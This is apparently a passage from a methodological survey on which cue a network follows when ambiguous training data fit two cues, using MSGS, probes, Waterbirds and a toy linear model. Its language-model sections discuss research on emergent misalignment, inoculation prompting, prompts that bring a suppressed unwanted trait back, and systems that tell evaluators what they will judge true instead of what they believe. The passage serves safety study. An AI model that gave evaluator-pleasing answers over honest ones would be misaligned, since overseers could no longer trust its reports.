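They call a failure goal misgeneralization if the reward is low but the behaviour is more probable for an agent than for a device. To check the definition, they made up example paths in a small grid world where every square was a possible goal. For a path to the goal's former location, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device, so the path was about e¹⁵·⁹, or eight million, times more probable for an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, the values were 72 and 69, and the estimated probability that it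 was an agent was only 7%.

The test gave the expected answers, but the researchers had designed the paths to be clear cases. The result also depends on which goals and rules the lists include. If the list of devices had no rule for "move right around obstacles", an agent with that habit could seem to be pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard and that the calculation becomes impractical in larger environments. They did not apply the test to CoinRun.

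A more practical test would start the agent beyond its supposed destination, or block its usual route and leave another open. An agent that turns back or takes a detour behaves as if it has a goal. The maze agents provide some evidence of this kind, because they reached the corner in mazes they had never seen, often by routes that must have included moves away from it.

### Fine-tuning on data that show two traits

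Developers of language models face a similar ambiguity when every training reply shows both a trait they want and one they don't. A model can learn both traits, so they don't compete the way two cues for a label do. Researchers therefore measure each trait separately on new prompts, and they aim for a model that shows only the wanted one.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from work by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, does this by intervening on the model's activations. The developer first finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept, and removes them while the model is being fine-tuned. For an activation vector h and a single direction v of length 1, the altered vector is

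h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4). The direction is removed both when the model computes its answer and when training calculates the weight updates, so using the concept does little to help the model during training. The training data stay ambiguous, and the developer indicates which trait is unwanted by choosing which directions to remove.

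In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others in nine experiments. For one experiment, they translated a set of harmful replies about extreme sports into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions.

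Another method, *inoculation prompting*, differs from inoculation data in that it adds no disambiguating examples. The developer fine-tunes the model with a prompt that instructs it to show the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt. Because the prompt already makes the unwanted part of the replies more likely, training builds less of it into the weights. Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of added weights trained beforehand on the unwanted trait alone. This adapter stays fixed while a second one is trained on the ambiguous data, and the developer keeps only the second.

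Averaged over the nine experiments, the adapter methods gave the best trade-offs between keeping one trait and suppressing the other. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse, although it slightly outperformed inoculation prompting in three experiments where no prompt could reliably produce the unwanted trait. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals are wide and the results varied greatly between experiments.

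In one of those three, the training data consisted only of French replies encoded with a cipher. With the adapter methods, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, so a model can learn just one of two traits that always appear together in its training data. With inoculation prompting, it learned the cipher too.

Tests on ordinary prompts can also miss a trait the model still has. Riché and colleagues found that, after inoculation prompting, prompts that contradicted the training instruction or merely shared its keywords could bring the unwanted trait back. Their basic adapter method left fewer and weaker triggers, though some of its variants left more.

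### When developers cannot mark the conflict cases

All these tests require someone to know which behaviour fits which goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a case where the developers may not know. An AI system that answers questions could learn to report what it believes or to give the answers its human evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are right about every training question, both behaviours earn the same reward.

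Their example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. Suppose a wind gauge jams at zero and the evaluators, who see only its readings, don't notice. An honest system that has worked out from the other measurements that it is windy would say so, but a system that predicts the evaluators' judgement would say there is no wind.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The theorem shows that training could produce a system that is not honest, but it does not show that this is likely. The outcome depends on the system's inductive bias, which developers can measure only on questions whose true answers they have established independently.

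## Do the control experiments make the comparison fair?

A conflict-set score shows a preference between two cues only if the model could have followed either one and nothing else in the experiment decided its answers. Researchers run control experiments to check this. Each control can exclude one alternative explanation, but leaves another open:

| Control | What it should exclude | What it leaves open |
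|---|---|---|
| Single-cue task | The model cannot learn one of the cues | One cue is much easier to learn than the other |
| New examples of the training kind | The model has not learned the task | The model uses some other cue that also fits |
| Ambiguous examples from new templates | Unfamiliar wording confuses the model | A shortcut that fits the new templates too |
| Helper task | The test inputs are of a kind the model has never seen | The helper task favours one of the rules |
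| Human baseline | Nobody could recognise the intended cue | People have experience that the model lacks |
| Many seeds | One unusual run produced the result | Every run has the same flaw in its data |

Some studies lack one or more of these controls. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, for example, compares models with people on BLiMP and on a set of language-understanding tasks, but gives no human score for MSGS. It treats a preference for linguistic cues as the ideal because it should help models handle unfamiliar sentences. Only a human baseline could show whether people who learned from the same ambiguous sentences would go by the adjective or by the word "the". The human participants would need single-cue controls too, since people may be unable to learn a cue that a network learns easily, as happened with the coloured patches in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

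### The nine control tasks in MSGS

Warstadt and colleagues built one control task of 30,000 sentences for each of their nine cues. As in the ambiguous tasks, the test sentences use new templates and, for cues that depend on particular words, new words. They did this because a classifier can learn even arbitrary labels perfectly if its training and test sentences come from the same source. They also made sure every word stem appeared in their models' pretraining text, so that unknown words could not cause a failure.

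Most models did almost perfectly, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly at detecting two of the four linguistic cues, adjectives and the control construction. The conclusion that models learn to represent linguistic features from little text therefore holds less well for these two cues.

The researchers also tried several other linguistic cues but dropped them because their models did not encode them. The antonym cue, which only RoBERTa-base could learn, used 21 pairs of adjectives and 21 pairs of verbs. Sentences with the other label contained synonyms, or a word and a more general one, so a model had to encode how the two meanings were related. Dropping this cue makes sense in a test of preference, but it also affects the claim that models detect linguistic cues long before they prefer them, because the four remaining linguistic cues are partly a selection of those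 that models detect early. For a cue like antonyms, detection seems to need billions of words of pretraining, and the gap between detecting and preferring could be much smaller.

### A pass does not make two cues equally easy

A model passes an MSGS control if the correlation between its predictions and the correct labels is at least 0.7. If it classifies 85 of 100 test sentences correctly for each label, the correlation is (85 × 85 − 15 × 15) / 10,000 = 0.70, so the threshold corresponds to about 85% accuracy. A model that gets 85% on the linguistic cue and 100% on the surface cue passes both controls.

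The training set may not be ambiguous for such a model. The two cues predict the labels equally well, but if the model also misjudges the linguistic cue on 15% of the training sentences, it gets a lower loss by following the surface cue.

Two cues can also differ in difficulty even when a model eventually learns both perfectly, and Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability accounts for this. Samuel and colleagues found that length was generally the hardest surface cue to detect in MSGS, and irregular verbs were the easiest linguistic cue. Most of Warstadt and colleagues' models followed the linguistic cue over length, which fits the idea that models choose the easier cue, but this evidence comes from only one of the five surface cues.

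The controls also don't always test the same version of a cue as the ambiguous tasks. Sentences with different linguistic cues have different typical lengths, so Warstadt and colleagues varied the word-count threshold for "long" across pairings. A single control task for length cannot match every threshold.

A better control would measure how many examples a model needs to learn each cue, or the cue's minimum description length, and then compare cues with similar values. The measurement would apply only to that model, since more pretraining can make one cue easier to learn and leave another unchanged. Also, if models prefer cues because they are easy to learn, then ease is part of the inductive bias, and an experiment that removed every difference in ease would remove what it was meant to measure. Researchers don't need to equalise the cues to predict that a model will follow title case,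 because observing that preference is enough. But to claim, as Warstadt and colleagues do, that pretraining teaches models which features matter, they have to show that the change in preference is more than a change in ease.

### What happens when researchers drop failed runs

If a pretrained model, fine-tuned at a particular learning rate, scored below the 0.7 threshold on the control for a cue, Warstadt and colleagues left that combination of model and learning rate out of their summary for every task involving the cue. The remaining results describe only the models that succeeded on the control, which can change the conclusion.

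Suppose a researcher tests eight combinations of pretrained model and learning rate on one ambiguous task. The numbers are invented:

| Combination | Control score for the linguistic cue | Linguistic bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0.60 | −0.7 |
| 7 | 0.50 | −0.9 |
| 8 | 0.30 | −1.0 |

The average bias score over all eight is −1.6 / 8 = −0.20, a preference for the surface cue. With the 0.7 threshold, only the first four count, and their average is 1.6 / 4 = 0.40, a preference for the linguistic cue. A threshold of 0.6 includes two more, and the average is 0.3 / 6 = 0.05, almost no preference.

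A developer who fine-tunes this model without checking the controls should expect an average of about −0.20. The average of 0.40 includes only models that had learned the linguistic cue and could therefore rely on either cue. We can't infer from it which cue the other four would have preferred if they had learned both, because whatever helped the first four learn the linguistic cue, such as a better learning rate, may also have made them rely on it.

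In MSGS, excluding models that failed the controls probably makes the main finding look weaker. Most failures were on two linguistic cues and came from models with little pretraining. Those models would probably have followed the surface cue, so leaving them out raises the average linguistic preference at small amounts of pretraining and narrows the gap with RoBERTa-base. The preference for linguistic cues still grew with pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues plotted the excluded results in grey in their chart of individual tasks.

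The researchers also selected models before any fine-tuning. They pretrained 25 models on each of the three smaller amounts of text and 10 on 1 billion words. From each group they kept three models of the same size that were best at predicting text. The results therefore describe unusually successful pretraining runs.

Selecting settings on the conflict set is more harmful. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, found that the official BabyLM software tuned a model's fine-tuning settings on the same sentences it used to test the model. A team that picks the settings with the best score on the conflict set is in effect selecting for the cue it scores as correct, even though the training data remain ambiguous.

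Samuel instead averaged 15 runs per task, using three learning rates and five seeds, and counted only the six ambiguous tasks. All five models he tested at 100 million words preferred surface cues, with averages from −0.43 to −0.68. In the official results, his own model, BootBERT, scored 0.28, and OPT-125M, one of the organisers' baselines, scored 0.13. The official average probably also includes the five control tasks, which could have raised it.

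For OPT-125M, Samuel measured −0.44 on the ambiguous tasks. Control scores averaging 0.82 would give an overall average of (5 × 0.82 − 6 × 0.44) / 11, or about 0.13, which matches the official figure. For BootBERT, which scored −0.68 on the ambiguous tasks, even perfect control scores would give only (5 − 6 × 0.68) / 11, or about 0.08. Tuning on the test sentences, or chance differences between runs, must account for the rest of its official average. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting controls separately and fixing the settings before looking at any conflict cases. They should also publish the averages with and without excluded runs, although the average over all runs still mixes models that reject a cue with models that never learned it.

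### Why a probe can learn random labels

Researchers also use probes to check that a network contains information about a cue it does not follow. However, a probe may succeed because of what it has learned from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way by training it on randomly assigned labels.

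Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as "plural noun", using the activations of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45, so "ran" might be labeled "adjective" in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels from English text.

A probe can still learn the random labels because a word's activations contain information about which word it is. The probe can identify "ran" and memorise its label without using any grammar. This works for every test word that also appeared in its training data, but the probe has to guess the rest. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

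| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are nearly equal on the real labels, but the large one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. On a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the random version of this task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training and is commonly used to prevent memorisation, did not reliably help.

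Comparisons between activations have the same problem. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe could rely on it more. Similarly, if a probe reads one cue from a network's activations more accurately than another, the first cue may have been easier for the probe to memorise. Comparing the probe's accuracy with chance does not rule this out.

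*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. High accuracy may then show only that the control is easy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses prompts got 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the study indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

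*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) recommends measuring description length instead, and claims that this avoids the need to tune the probe's size. A researcher can also test the probe on words absent from its training data, as Warstadt and colleagues did with their classifiers.

### When the helper task teaches the rule

A helper task can supply the evidence that the experimenter withheld from the main task. This happened when McCoy and colleagues trained a network on questions and tense together, where the copied sentences supplied the missing evidence.

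An experimenter can look for such leaks by checking whether the two rules would give different outputs on any helper example. This check is necessary but not sufficient. The copying task passes it, because copying a sentence gives the same output under either question rule, yet Qin and colleagues changed which rule the network preferred by changing the copied sentences.

The better remedy is to train with several helper tasks, and without any, and see whether the preference stays the same. But a network trained without a helper task may fail simply because the test sentences are unfamiliar. Warstadt and colleagues omitted the helper task because their models had already been pretrained on ordinary English. That solution doesn't work for measuring the bias of an untrained network, because ordinary English also contains evidence about grammar.

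### A third cue that nobody intended

A property that the experimenter has not noticed can also match the labels, and it can decide the conflict cases. The BabyLM organisers explain MSGS with four short sentences. The linguistic cue is whether the sentence has an adjective, and the surface cue is whether it contains "the". The last column below adds a property that their explanation doesn't mention:

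| Use | Sentence | Adjective | "The" | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | The big dog barked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, label 0 | A dog barked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | A big dog barked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conflict | The dog barked | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that answers 1 for "A big dog barked" and 0 for "The dog barked" could have learned about adjectives, or it could just be counting words. The real dataset uses many more sentence types than these simplified examples, but they show how a model that relies on a surface cue can get a perfect linguistic bias score. Running more seeds would not distinguish the two explanations, because word count would fit the labels in every run.

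Warstadt and colleagues guarded against several cues of this kind. For the adjective cue, they used 19 templates and included test sentences such as "Lincoln was president", because otherwise a single lowercase word after "was" would always have been an adjective. They contrasted irregular past-tense verbs such as "slept" with plural present-tense verbs such as "meow". Other verb forms come with a marker such as "-s" or "have", and a model could have relied on the marker without knowing which verbs are irregular.

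The general remedy is to vary the third cue independently of the label in the training data, so it doesn't predict the label. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can vary it in the conflict set. For example, "The dog barked loudly" has four words and no adjective, so it distinguishes word counting from the intended rule.

This works only for cues that someone has thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no cues give 1,024 combinations, of which only two appear in a fully ambiguous training set. Photographs are harder because an experimenter often can't change one property alone. Style transfer, for example, carries pieces of an object's outline along with its texture.

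### A prompt that never changes

If a property is present in every training example, the training data contain no evidence about what a model should do when it is absent. For example, if a prompt is always present, "answer in French" and "answer in French when this prompt is present" fit the data equally well. Experimenters tend to ignore such properties because they cannot help a model tell one label from another.

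This affects the evidence for inoculation prompting, because the developer removes the prompt after training. *Inoculation Prompting*, which proposed the method, reports a selective effect. When every training reply was in Spanish and in capitals, adding the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" led the model to learn to write in capitals but still answer in English. But a model that had learned to apply all of its training only when the prompt was present would also show less of the unwanted trait without it.

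Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a forum post that repeated and extended seven experiments from two papers. They compared prompts that ask for the unwanted trait with irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." An irrelevant prompt asks for no trait, so if it also weakens the unwanted trait the model shows later, the change of context must be responsible.

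In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples to answer playfully in French, aiming to keep the French and suppress the playfulness. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits. In the same set of tests, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits. When the researchers used thousands of differently worded inoculation prompts, most of the French came back and the playfulness increased only slightly.

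Three other experiments measured emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, insecure code or examples of exploiting flawed scoring rules. Misalignment was weaker when the researchers trained with one ordinary prompt and tested with another. This is a serious problem for any study that changes the prompt between training and testing in its intervention but not in its baseline.

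The results varied. When the arithmetic answers were in Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise better, while the fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both. Riché and Warncke used one seed for each data point and could not determine how much of inoculation prompting's effect comes from the change of context. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts asking for the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, which is evidence that the change of context doesn't explain the whole effect. Across three base models, strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

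A prompt can also mislead if it asks for exactly what the training replies do, because the model already produces such replies and has little left to learn. Riché and Warncke suspect that a prompt directly asking for insecure code reduced misalignment partly because training changed the model very little.

The same confound can arise in an ordinary ambiguous-cue experiment. If a model is fine-tuned on reviews with one fixed instruction and tested with another, a change in its answers may come from the new instruction rather than the conflict between cues. Using the same instruction in training and testing avoids this, but the measured preference may then hold only for that instruction. Varying the instruction during training and adding an irrelevant instruction as a placebo give a more general result.

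Varying the wording has limits too. In most of Riché and Warncke's experiments, rephrasing the inoculation prompt brought back both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so it removed the confound but also changed how well the method worked. A tester may also fail to recognise which prompts count as the same context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similar wording is an incomplete guide to which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. Prompts were more likely to do so when their activations resembled those from the training prompt, which a researcher cannot judge by reading the text.

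## What does a choice on conflict cases reveal about what the network learned?

A conflict-set score shows which cue a network's answers followed on the conflict cases that the experimenter chose. Researchers often use it to support stronger claims. If a network trained on ambiguous data always follows cue B when the cues conflict, they may conclude that the network does not use cue A, or that it does not *represent* cue A, meaning that its activations contain no information about A. Each claim needs its own test:

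| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The network follows B when the cues conflict | Conflict set |
| The network does not use A | Change A, leave B as it is, and look for any change in the output |
| The network does not represent A | Train a probe to read A, and compare it with a probe on an untrained network |

Most ambiguous-cue experiments test only which cue a network follows when the two disagree. A network that always follows cue B in these cases can still use cue A, and it can also carry information about A that has no effect on its answers. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, Wetzel (2024) similarly notes that a formula fitted to a network's outputs may reproduce them without capturing the features the network uses.

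A claim based on one set of conflict cases may not hold for another. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. Pairs that share many words are often implications in this dataset, which makes shared words a misleading cue. On pairs that share many words but have no implication, the model got 93.6% right when the pairs came from the dataset's own held-out examples but only 56.2% right when they came from HANS, a test set designed to catch reliance on shared words. HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the model's errors there may come from unfamiliar grammar.

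### A network with two weights

The difference between following a cue and using it is visible in a network small enough to solve by hand. Its input is a pair of numbers, one for each cue, and its output is

w_A × A + w_B × B

The network predicts label +1 when its output is positive and −1 when it is negative. Every training input is either (1, 3) with label +1 or (−1, −3) with label −1. Each cue predicts the label perfectly, but cue B, the second coordinate, is three times as large as cue A.

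Many pairs of weights classify these inputs correctly. A standard choice is the smallest pair that gives each input an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, which means minimising w_A² + w_B² while keeping w_A + 3w_B at 1 or more. The shortest route from the origin to the line w_A + 3w_B = 1 runs in the direction (1, 3), so the weights have the form (c, 3c). Substituting these into the equation gives c + 9c = 1, so the weights are (0.1, 0.3). Ordinary training from zero weights reaches the same ratio, because every update is a multiple of (1, 3).

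The table compares this network with another that also fits the training data but ignores A:

| Test input (A, B) | Output with weights (0.1, 0.3) | Follows | Output with weights (0, 1/3) | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | −0.8 | B | −1 | B |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | B | −0.33 | B |
| (1, −0.2) | 0.04 | A | −0.07 | B |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | A | 0 | neither |

On conflict inputs as strong as the training inputs, both networks follow B every time, so they get the same conflict-set score. They differ when B is weak or absent. The network with weights (0.1, 0.3) follows A when B is less than a third as strong as A, and it gets the right answer from A alone when B is absent. It therefore "prefers B" only over a certain range of cue strengths.

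An experimenter can find that range with *graded conflicts*, in which one cue conflicts with the other at several strengths. Hermann and colleagues did this for artificial cues by using evenly spread test points. For images, an experimenter could blend in a texture at several levels of opacity. Some cues, such as a sentence beginning with "the", have no intermediate strengths, so an experimenter can at most remove them.

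### Testing with one cue removed

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran a test of this kind on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The label is landbird or waterbird, and the background matches it in 95% of the standard training images. They also made an ambiguous training set in which the background always matches the label. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and reported its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

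After ambiguous training, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as the one trained on grey, and it used the birds to classify images when the background offered no competing cue.

The researchers then reversed the problem, making the background the label and the bird the misleading cue. A network trained without mismatched images had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1%, but reached 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. They concluded that the network relies on the background when classifying birds and on the bird when classifying backgrounds.

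That can't be right for the ambiguous version, because without mismatched images the two problems are the same. Every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so the labels are identical and nothing in training indicates which cue the researchers will count as correct. If the two runs behaved alike, their results describe a single pattern. The network followed the bird on about 38% of one kind of conflict image and about 64% (100 − 36.1) of the other. The average is about 51%, so it had no clear preference between the cues. It did prefer one label, which it gave to a little over 60% of both kinds of conflict image. Worst-group accuracy makes such a network look biased towards whichever cue the researchers call misleading.

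Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the network's *logits*, the class scores it converts into probabilities. On Waterbirds, the logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The two-weight network also adds its cues together, so it may be a reasonable model of this larger one.

One weakness of removing a cue as a test is that the altered image can contain a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues noticed this in images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second picture. Blacking out the digit might suggest a 1, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0.

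The network may also treat A differently when B is absent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied a network that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training photographs showed a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Some of the network's units responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Testing the network with the patch removed would therefore show it using the lesion, even though these units ignore the lesion when the patch is present. The researchers inferred this from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a unit responds to, and they warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

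To find out whether a network uses A while B is present, an experimenter has to change A and leave B in place. Changing A can affect the output without affecting the answer. In the two-weight network, changing (1, 3) to (−1, 3) lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, but the answer stays +1. Shah and colleagues used their scrambling test to measure both the output and the answer in some of their networks. This gives their conclusion that those networks did not use the complex cues much stronger support than a conflict-set score would.

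### What happens to the cue that loses

Probes can test whether a network still represents a cue that it doesn't follow. *What shapes feature representations?*, by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, used them to compare networks before and after training. Each of their Trifeature images shows an object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They made 100 versions of each combination by rotating and moving the object, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on seven values of each cue, then trained linear probes to predict each cue from the upper layers. The cues were uncorrelated in the probes' training images, so a shape probe couldn't succeed by using colour.

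The probes performed well above chance, which was 14.3%, even on networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest cue to read, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before any training. On Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones, probes on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time (chance was 4.3%). Being able to read a cue from a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about that cue.

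Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks to classify one cue while the other two varied independently. Training made the relevant cue easier to decode (*enhancement*), unless it was already perfectly decodable. The irrelevant cues became harder to decode than in the untrained network (*suppression*), but probes could still decode them better than chance.

They then made two ambiguous training sets of 4,900 images, one in which shape and colour always agreed and one in which shape and texture did. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50. In some layers, the less decodable cue was harder to decode than before training, although it had predicted every label. This was true of shape in both architectures when it was paired with colour, and of texture in AlexNet when it was paired with shape. Training on ambiguous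 data can therefore remove information about a perfectly predictive cue, as well as leaving it unused.

The ranking of colour, shape and texture was the same as in the untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that probing a network before training could predict, with little computation, which cues it will use. They tested only two pairs of cues, leaving out colour against texture. The experiment also measured only how well each cue could be decoded and included no conflict images, so it shows which cue the trained networks represented better but not which one they would have followed.

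The researchers also measured how much a network used each cue in their second dataset, where each input was a list of 32 bits. A single linear layer could compute the easy cue from the first 16 bits. The difficult cue was whether exactly one of two particular bits in the other 16 was 1, so neither bit was informative without the other. The researchers kept the difficult cue's match with the label at 90% of examples and varied the easy cue's match from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and tested its reliance on each cue with data in which the other cue was uninformative.

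When the easy cue predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the difficult one. When the easy cue matched 80% of labels, the network already preferred it, even though the difficult cue still predicted the label better. Linear probes could decode the easy cue fairly well even when it was uninformative, but they could decode the difficult cue reliably only when the network was using it. A probe with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better, so the network was probably not storing the difficult cue in a nonlinear form that the linear probes missed. When the network preferred the easy cue, it also represented the difficult one poorly.

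Individual input bits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, even those in the half of the input that didn't predict the label. The network had kept the bits that make up the difficult cue but mostly lost their combination. A researcher who probed only for single bits would have concluded that the network still represented the cue.

In the same study, when the easy cue predicted the label 65% of the time and the difficult cue 90%, the easy cue became more decodable early in training, then less decodable as the network learned the difficult one. So a probe's result depends on the checkpoint. The study also found that a network trained to report both cues had activations very similar to those of a network trained with a perfectly predictive easy cue. A similarity score between networks can therefore miss a cue that one of them represents.

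### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations below it. If a network follows the background because its last layer gives the background too much weight, changing those weights should be enough to make it follow the bird. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network as usual, froze every layer except the last, and replaced that layer with a new one trained on a small set in which every combination of cues was equally common.

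The two-weight network shows why this can work. Suppose the new set contains (1, 3) and (1, −3) with label +1, and (−1, −3) and (−1, 3) with label −1. The weights must now satisfy both w_A + 3w_B ≥ 1 and w_A − 3w_B ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w_A ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which gives B zero weight even though the inputs still contain both cues.

After training on Waterbirds without mismatched images, a pretrained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%. Retraining its last layer on balanced images raised this to 89.9%. The same researchers found a similar pattern with the standard version of the dataset, where retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*). A network trained with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst combination of label and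 misleading cue, scored 90.6% without retraining and 90% with it. Across six datasets, specialised methods such as group DRO improved on ordinary training by at most 1 or 2 points once the last layer was retrained, so most of their advantage came from weighting the cues better and little from representing them better.

Waterbirds can't show that ambiguous training taught the network about birds, however. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the lower layers on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species among its classes, scored 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9%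 to only 53.9%, though the dataset has fewer than 5,000 training images, very few for learning to recognise birds from scratch.

A better test starts from random weights and uses cues that a network can learn from the available data. As in Shah and colleagues' experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues joined an image of a 0 or 1 to a second picture, and each predicted the label perfectly. The second picture was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. On conflict images, a ResNet-20 always predicted the label that matched the 0 or 1. They then fitted a new last layer to classify the second picture.

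They also fitted one to a network that had trained only on the 0s and 1s. This baseline is necessary because detectors learned from one kind of picture can be useful for another. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. After ambiguous training, accuracy was 99% for 7s and 9s, well above the baseline, but about the same as the baseline for clothing and vehicles. So only the 7s and 9s give good evidence that a network learned about a cue during ambiguous training without following it. When 1% or 5% of the training images were conflict cases, the network beat the baseline on all three.

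These results are compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's. They found that unused cues are partly suppressed but often still decodable, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that partly suppressed cues can still be usable by a new last layer. Both groups also found cases where a network keeps little or nothing about a cue beyond what it would have had anyway.

Retraining the last layer can't change what earlier layers have learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' stylised photographs, shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training every layer on those photographs gave 81.4%, so most of the shift towards shape depended on earlier layers. Le and colleagues found that last-layer retraining kept some of the units that switch from the lesion to the patch. Retraining can change the weight on such a unit, but not what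 the unit responds to.

A cue can also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*) fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. A probe on the last layer alone may therefore miss a cue that an earlier layer still represents.

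It is also not fully clear why last-layer retraining works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that it can improve worst-group accuracy even when the retraining examples are as unbalanced as the original training data. The paper proposed an explanation based on *neural collapse*, in which the activations for each class bunch together late in training, but its experiments didn't support it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from something other than balanced data, so a successful retraining is weaker evidence about the original network than a probe with a proper baseline.

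### What a middling score can mean

When a network follows cue A on about half of the conflict cases, at least five explanations are possible. Two of the four rules that fit two bits already produce that score, and the shape-bias ratio can also be 50% for a network that rarely gives either answer. The table lists a test for each explanation:

| Explanation of a 50% score | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
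|---|---|---|
| The network guesses on conflict cases | Compare two runs' answers to the same cases | The runs agree on about half of them |
| The network answers 1 only if both cues are present | Score the two kinds of conflict case separately | It follows A on 0% of one kind and 100% of the other |
| The network adds the cues, and they are about equally strong | Weaken one cue | The answers shift towards the other cue |
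| Each case has its own answer | Compare runs, then sort the cases by other properties | The runs agree, and some property predicts the answers |
| Some runs follow A and others follow B | Score each run separately | Scores are near 0% or near 100% |

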